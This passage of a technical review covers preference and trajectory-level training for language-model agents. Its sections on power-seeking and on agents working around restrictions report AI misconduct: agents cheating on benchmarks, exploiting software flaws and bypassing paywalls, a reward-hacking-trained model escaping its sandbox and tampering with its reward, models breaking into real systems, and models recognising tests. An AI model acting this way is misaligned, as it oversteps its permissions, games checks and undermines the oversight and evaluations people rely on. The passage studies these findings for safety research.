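Instruction tuning combines imitation with training on preferences, so the experiment can't show which of the two the later stage weakened. Safe behavior doesn't always fade in later training. Most of the caution learned from DPO on ToolEmu survived a further round of DPO for helpfulness, though that round may have been too weak to remove it.

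### Does this training encourage power-seeking?

Some researchers expect reinforcement learning to make models seek power. They argue that staying in operation, acquiring resources and avoiding oversight help with almost any goal, so a system trained hard to reach goals may come to pursue these things too. This argument is known as instrumental convergence.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think, using 76 prompts about situations such as a model evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed this kind of instrumental reasoning.

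| Checkpoint | Responses with instrumental reasoning | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| DPO | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final | 11.8% | 5–20% |

The rate ended below its starting point, which counts against the idea that more reinforcement learning always leads to more power-seeking. Thirteen prompts produced such reasoning after SFT but not in the final model, while 3 did so only in the final model. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

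Part of the early rise could be an effect of preference training, since the largest increase between neighboring stages before the decline came with DPO. After DPO, the model began using instrumental reasoning on 18 prompts and stopped on 8. The evidence for this effect is weaker, because a difference this large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

The peak at step 200 is even less certain. A second judge model agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses from that checkpoint, little better than chance, compared with 88% for the final checkpoint. Alparslan and colleagues also limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off long reasoning before the model gave an answer. If reasoning length changed during training, that could have affected the scores.

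These were written answers to described situations, and the reinforcement learning mostly rewarded correct work on mathematics, code and similar tasks. A decline in such answers doesn't show that an agent with tools would become safer, just as the search agents' refusals didn't show how they would search.

### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent rewarded for task success gets the same reward however it reaches the result. The K2 Team had a judge model review 500 passing attempts by their released model on Terminal-Bench, and it flagged 24 as cheating. In one, the agent accidentally deleted the data it was supposed to recover, then found the benchmark's solution in a public code repository. Counting these attempts as failures lowers the pass rate from 70.2% to 66.9%.

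Similar behavior has affected real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four categories. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. These cases involve finished models, so they can't show which stage of training caused the behavior.

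An August 2026 experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), gives more direct evidence about cause because it compares a model before and after training. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The original model and several released models did not behave as badly. The experiment shows that rewarding successful cheating can make an agent willing to do harm to complete a task.

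It doesn't show how much such environments contributed to the behavior of released models. Anthropic suspects they contributed and calls them a disproportionately large source of misaligned behavior, though not the only one. During a month-long review in spring 2026, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its training mix for problems including cheating and broken tasks. Rewards meant to improve a model's character can fail in the same way. In one training run, a model learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers, much as InstructGPT had learned to hedge. Anthropic discarded three days of that training.

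Another set of cases was more serious, but its cause is less clear. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic found that the models pursued their task recklessly and explained away evidence that the systems were real.

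Anthropic's researchers searched the training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single cause. They saw examples during reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Adding more environments designed to teach aligned behavior reduced the biased reasoning. These environments were also part of reinforcement learning, so the effect of this stage depends heavily on what it rewards. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents independently.

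When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, the model involved took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. OpenAI reports that reasoning about such features of a situation increased during capability-focused reinforcement learning in its o3 model and later ones, and that models' awareness of being tested has already affected safety evaluation results. A model may therefore score better on a safety test after this training partly because it recognizes the test more often.

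## Does it work better to compare whole trajectories?

Comparing whole trajectories can produce better agents than imitation alone or comparing single replies, although most of the evidence comes from 2024 studies of small models. When software can check whether a task succeeded, comparisons have no clear advantage over using that check as a reward. One label for a whole trajectory also doesn't show which action was wrong, and in one benchmark even the best judges picked the better trajectory only about 70% of the time.

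### Why the normalizer no longer cancels

Standard DPO can ignore the normalizer $Z(x)$ because both replies answer the same prompt. Two attempts at a multi-step task share only their first state. Applying the DPO formula separately at each step gives the reward

$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \beta \log Z(s_t)$$

To compare a preferred trajectory of $T_w$ steps with a rejected one of $T_l$ steps, add up the rewards along each and subtract. Besides the policy terms, this leaves

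$$\beta\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \log Z(s_t^w) - \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \log Z(s_t^l)\Big]$$

The two terms for $t = 0$ cancel, but the later ones don't. By the third step, one agent may be on a booking page while the other is reading an error message. Calculating $Z$ for each of these states would require summing over every action the agent could take there.

Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, got around this by treating the whole trajectory as one long reply to the task instruction $u$. There is then a single normalizer, $Z(u)$, which is the same for both trajectories and cancels. The environment's probabilities cancel too, so the loss depends only on the agent's own actions:

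$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid s_t^w)} - \beta \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid s_t^l)}\Big)$$

This derivation assumes that an agent can make any trajectory more likely, but an agent doesn't control what its tools return. Suppose two runs send the same search query and only one gets a useful page. The loss rewards everything the agent did after getting the useful page and penalizes what it did in the other run, even if that was the best response to a useless page. The problem disappears if a tool always returns the same result for the same call.

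### How DMPO removes it

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty instead. Their method, DMPO, doesn't limit how far the policy moves in each state. It limits changes in how often the agent reaches each combination of state and action, with later steps discounted. This frequency is the occupancy measure, $d(s, a)$, and the best solution has a familiar form:

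$$d^*(s, a) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d_{\mathrm{ref}}(s, a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(s, a)}{\beta}\right)$$

Since $d$ is a single distribution over all combinations, one constant $Z$ normalizes it everywhere. The $\beta \log Z$ terms then fail to cancel only when the two trajectories differ in length. Without discounting, for example, a 15-step trajectory contains ten more copies of the term than a 5-step one. DMPO divides each trajectory's total by the sum of its discount factors, which leaves one copy on each side, and the two cancel.

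The resulting loss looks like the one above, except that the term for the action at step $t$ of a $T$-step trajectory has the weight

$$\phi(t, T) = \frac{\gamma^t - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

The first action always has a weight of 1. In a ten-step trajectory with $\gamma = 0.9$, the sixth action has a weight of 0.37 and the last only 0.06. Early actions count more because they affect every state that follows. That could be the wrong emphasis for a task whose most serious mistake comes at the end, such as paying for the wrong item.

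DMPO is still an approximation. Each state of a language-model agent contains the full history of the task, so the agent can't reach a later state without passing through the earlier ones. Shi and colleagues note that the ideal occupancy measure may therefore be unachievable.

### Learning from failed attempts

Song and colleagues' method is called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), and it works as follows:

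1. SFT on expert trajectories produces a first agent.
2. The agent attempts each training task once.
3. Each attempt forms a pair with the expert's trajectory for the same task, and the one with the higher task reward is preferred. Pairs with equal rewards are discarded.
4. Trajectory-level DPO trains the agent on these pairs.
5. The new agent attempts the tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

The preferences here come from the task's own reward rather than from human comparisons. The table shows Llama 2 7B's average reward out of 100. The ScienceWorld (simulated science experiments) and ALFWorld scores are for unfamiliar variations of the tasks.

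| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT including the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO on task reward | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Learning from failures helped more than adding further successes. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's poor results to unstable training, so those results may not show that learning from preferences works better than reinforcement learning on task success. Later reinforcement learning has worked far better in the same environment, ALFWorld, where it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 65 points.

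ETO raised scores on WebShop and ScienceWorld for two rounds, but they fell from the third round on. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and later rounds left the agent worse than it was after SFT alone. The expert trajectories and training tasks never changed, so the agent probably overfitted to them. ETO also needed a competent agent to start from. When applied to a Llama model without SFT, it lowered the WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5.

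DMPO's more careful derivation made only a modest difference. When the rejected trajectories included repetitive or meaningless actions, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but never by more than 2.5 points. Its advantage was clearest with long rejected trajectories, where DPO's performance dropped quickly and DMPO's held steady.

The choice of pairs mattered more. Removing the noisy rejected trajectories raised the scores of DMPO-trained Llama 2 by 3 to 11 points. With these cleaner pairs, DMPO scored 0.3 to 3.9 points higher than ETO.

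### Which action was wrong?

A label on a whole trajectory doesn't identify which actions deserve the credit or blame, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Suppose a task has ten steps, the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, and all ten must be right. The agent fails 65% of the time, and a failed run contains 1.5 wrong steps on average. The other 8.5 are correct, but trajectory-level DPO pushes down the probability of all ten. It also pushes up the probability of the actions in the successful run, so the two effects cancel where both runs took the same action in the same state, but not after the runs diverge.

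With enough pairs, good actions should appear more often in successes than in failures. But this takes more data as tasks get longer, because each action has less influence on the result.

Comparing individual actions would avoid the problem if the labels were accurate. Song and colleagues tried this by replaying the expert's first steps, letting the agent choose the next action, and judging that action by the final reward. With the same settings as ETO, the WebShop score dropped to 8.3. Gentler training raised it to 62.8, still below ETO's 67.4.

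They suspect that a single final reward is too poor an estimate of an action's quality. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%. If the agent plays out each action once and the outcomes differ, the worse action will come out ahead 40% of the time.

### Step-level pairs from tree search

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, obtained better estimates by trying actions repeatedly. They used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to explore websites:

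1. On each page, the model proposes several actions, and a second copy of it, the critic, ranks them by how useful they look.
2. A rule similar to UCB picks an action, balancing its success so far against how rarely the search has tried it.
3. The agent continues to the end of the task, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The search uses this result to update the average for every action along the way.

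Each action's value combines its average result with the critic's ranking:

$$Q(s, a) = \alpha\, Q_{\mathrm{search}}(s, a) + (1 - \alpha)\, Q_{\mathrm{critic}}(s, a)$$

Two actions on the same page become a preference pair if their values differ by more than a threshold. Both actions are taken in the same state, so the normalizer cancels and standard DPO applies. If the preferences reflect accurate long-run values, DPO produces the optimal policy for the whole task, $\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s) \exp(Q(s, a)/\beta)$. This matches the earlier result about raters who judge by regret, since ranking actions in one state by $Q^*$ is the same as ranking them by regret. In practice, the search measures how well the current agent does after each action, which can differ from how well an ideal agent would do.

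The main test was booking tables on the live restaurant site OpenTable, with GPT-4V judging whether each booking had succeeded.

| Training of Llama 3 70B | Bookings completed |
|---|---|
| No further training | 18.6% |
| SFT on 600 successful trajectories | 67.2% |
| SFT, then trajectory-level DPO | 71.8% |
| SFT, then step-level DPO without the critic | 75.2% |
| SFT, then step-level DPO with the critic | 81.7% |

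On OpenTable, most of the improvement came from imitating successful attempts. Step-level pairs then added 14.5 points, compared with 4.6 for whole trajectories. On WebShop, the score was only 0.9 points higher with step-level pairs than with trajectory-level DPO. Putta and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to WebShop's shorter tasks, which take 6.8 steps on average, compared with 13.9 on OpenTable.

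The WebShop agent trained with trajectory-level DPO almost always chose from the first page of search results without looking at the next. Searching over possible actions during the task made up for this weak exploration. It raised the original WebShop agent's success rate from 28.6% to 48.4% without any training, and the trained OpenTable agent's from 81.7% to 95.4%.

Tree search needs a way to go back and try another action, which many real tasks don't allow. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent exploring on its own could make hard-to-reverse mistakes with emails, payments or official filings.

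### Comparing whole conversations

Multi-turn RLHF still labels whole conversations, but it uses a learned estimate to divide credit among the turns. Lang and colleagues first trained a reward model on comparisons between complete conversations with the same opening. During reinforcement learning, the reward comes only at the end, while a KL penalty applies at every turn. A second network, the value model, predicts the final result from the conversation so far. If the prediction rises from 0.4 to 0.7 after a clarifying question and the user's answer, the question gets credit for the increase.

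They also developed multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), which doesn't reduce preferences to a single score. The model holds two conversations from the same starting point, and a preference model estimates the chance that a judge would prefer the first. Training aims for a policy that does well against every alternative:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that the judge prefers a conversation by $\pi$ to one by $\pi'$. This objective makes sense even when preferences are circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a pattern that no single score can represent.

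In the simulated lessons, teachers trained with multi-turn RLHF beat teachers trained on single replies in 55% of comparisons at 770 million parameters and 82% at 3 billion. The better of two MTPO versions beat the single-reply teachers in 72% of comparisons with the smaller model and more than 90% with the larger. Gemini Ultra judged these comparisons and also supplied the training labels, so the results show how well each method learned Gemini Ultra's preferences.

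A second task, in which a simulated car dealer tried to sell to a customer at the highest price, compared these methods with training on an ordinary reward. Reinforcement learning on the sale price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 when trained only on which of two conversations was better, and 58.6 with a preference model trained on existing data. Multi-turn RLHF reached 53.2 with the same data. Comparisons can thus teach an agent nearly as much as the reward does, but the labels here were calculated from the sale prices, and human judgments would be noisier.

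### Can judges tell which trajectory is better?

If a task has no built-in reward, a person or model must compare the trajectories. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested how well models do this. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, contains 1,171 pairs in four families:

| Family | Pairs | What a good agent does | Typical fault in the worse trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
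| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests promptly | Helps first and refuses later |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Answers directly or admits a limit | Claims to have used a tool |
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the request | Ignores a changed budget or repeats calls |
| Error recovery | 361 | Finds out why a call failed and adapts | Repeats the same failed call |

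About 70% of the trajectories came from different models attempting the same tasks, so many of the mistakes arose naturally. Fixed rules produced another 8%, for example by swapping a constraint or inserting a needless call. The remaining 22% were altered versions, including good trajectories in which a language model had changed one detail of the agent's text but not the tool calls or results. Judges therefore couldn't rely on obvious cues such as length or formatting.

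A panel of language models scored the trajectories, and the researchers discarded unclear cases. Two people also compared 291 of the trajectory pairs. They agreed well beyond chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.71 and 0.86 (1 means perfect agreement), and agreed least on complex planning.

The next table shows how often each type of judge picked the better trajectory, from the worst model of that type to the best. Guessing would score 50%.

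| Family | Reward models that output a score | Reward models that write a critique | General language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 49–59% | 57–62% | 41–85% |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 55–67% | 61–69% | 50–76% |
| Hard multi-turn planning | 49–66% | 59–62% | 36–69% |
| Error recovery | 49–75% | 62–67% | 52–75% |
| Average of all test sets | 53–69% | 65–66% | 51–70% |

No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on safety, at 85%, but scored only 46% on hard multi-turn planning. That set has 73 pairs, so GPT-5's score there is consistent with guessing. Newer models have surpassed all of these judges and may do better.

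Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. General language models declined most steeply, probably because they had to read both trajectories at once. The longest single trajectory had about 30,000 tokens, so few pairs can have exceeded 32,000 tokens.

The number of turns had a different effect. On trajectories with more than 30 turns, language models still averaged 66%, while reward models that output a score fell to 52%. A long conversation of short messages may be easier to judge than a few very long tool results.

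Judges made some errors consistently. They often rewarded needless tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call, and preferred an agent that carried out the user's original plan over one that noticed a change. Random errors average out over many pairs, but training on these errors would teach an agent to make useless calls.

An imperfect judge can still help choose among finished attempts. Wang and colleagues had a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters attempt each BFCL task four times. Picking an attempt at random scored 49.3, and always picking the best one would have scored 61.5. Using the picks of the most accurate judge, Qwen-Plus, scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain.

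### Scoring each action

Another option is to score actions directly against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026), a report from the Nanbeige LLM Lab at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes this for a small agent model. The rubrics cover the accuracy of each tool call and how much useful information each turn adds. Reinforcement learning combines these scores with a reward for the final result.

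Suppose an agent completes a task despite a malformed call on its second turn. Rewarding only the result would make every action the agent took more likely, including the malformed call. Penalizing that turn counteracts the reward for the malformed call without discouraging the other actions.

During this training, the action error rate fell by about 20%, and the score on held-out tasks rose from 66.0 to a peak of 71.0. The report has no comparison with training on results alone, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the rubrics. The developers trained only on fairly easy tasks with short trajectories, where credit assignment is less of a problem.

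An earlier stage of the same pipeline improved the agent much more without comparing trajectories. In that stage, the developers used RLHF with a reward model that scored single responses, favoring correct, well-formatted answers that ended properly. On PinchBench-V2, a test of everyday agent tasks, the agent's score rose from 55.9 after SFT to 71.1 after the first round of RLHF and 75.5 after the second.

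*Nanbeige 4.2-3B* attributes the gain to fewer loops and malformed outputs. That can't explain all of it, because the score rose by 15 points in the first round even though the share of malformed or overlong outputs grew from 5.4% to 8.2%. Average output length fell by more than a third in the same round. The gain is the largest on an agent benchmark from any preference stage described so far, but this stage also rewarded correctness, so it tests more than the effect of human preferences.

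Judging the process can also be easier than judging the answer. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained agents that search the web and run code. They asked a judge model whether the agent's tool calls had gathered everything it needed, rather than whether its final answer was correct. On 925 human-labeled trajectories, the judge was right 74.6% of the time when asked about the tool calls and 65.3% when asked about the final answer.

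Training on the new question also led to better answers. On 855 questions with known answers, the 8-billion-parameter agent got 51.6% right, compared with 45.2% for an agent trained on judgments of its final answers. Part of this difference arose because Li and colleagues also had a separate model write the answer. The agents already differed by 3 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, before either reward was used.

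### Comparisons or success checks?

Long trajectories take people a long time to compare. An average error-recovery pair in Plan-RewardBench contains about 7,700 tokens, or nearly 6,000 words, and takes more than 20 minutes to read. Ten thousand such pairs would take over 3,000 hours. Running a project's tests can check a finished code repair without a human reader, although someone has to write the tests first.

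Training the raters may not solve the problem either. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to follow a particular model of preference, such as regret, and then gave them a new task. The training did not carry over for one of the models, possibly because it had tired the raters.

Turning a check's results into preference pairs loses information. A pair shows which trajectory did better, but not whether both were good or both were bad, and ETO discards every task on which the agent does as well as the expert. Pairs are still convenient because they allow training on stored trajectories, without new attempts that could cause harm. DMPO is still used for this, for example in *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which applies it to command-line agents and uses automatic checks to determine which trajectory is better.

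In the RUBAS experiments, the clearest recent comparison, training Qwen3-8B directly on the reward with reinforcement learning made it safer and better at tool calls than using DPO on whole trajectories ranked by the same reward. The comparison would be fairer if DPO also received new trajectories throughout training, as reinforcement learning did.

### Where preferences are still needed

Many qualities of an agent's work can't be checked automatically. Software can confirm that an email went to the right person, but not that its tone suited a grieving customer. A research report can cite real sources throughout and still leave out what the reader wanted to know.

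Consent is even harder to check. If a restaurant has no table at seven, an agent can book one for eight or ask the user first. A database would show a valid booking at eight, but only the user can say whether the agent should have asked first. Developers can write rules for cases they foresee, such as always asking before deleting a folder. For other cases, they need judgments from people, preferably those who have seen how the task turned out.

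Checks and preferences can also be combined. Nemotron-Cascade's instruction training gave a response no reward if it broke an instruction, and used the reward model's score only to rank the responses that passed. For an agent, the same rule would compare tone and consideration only among trajectories that completed the task, so a better tone could not make up for failing it.
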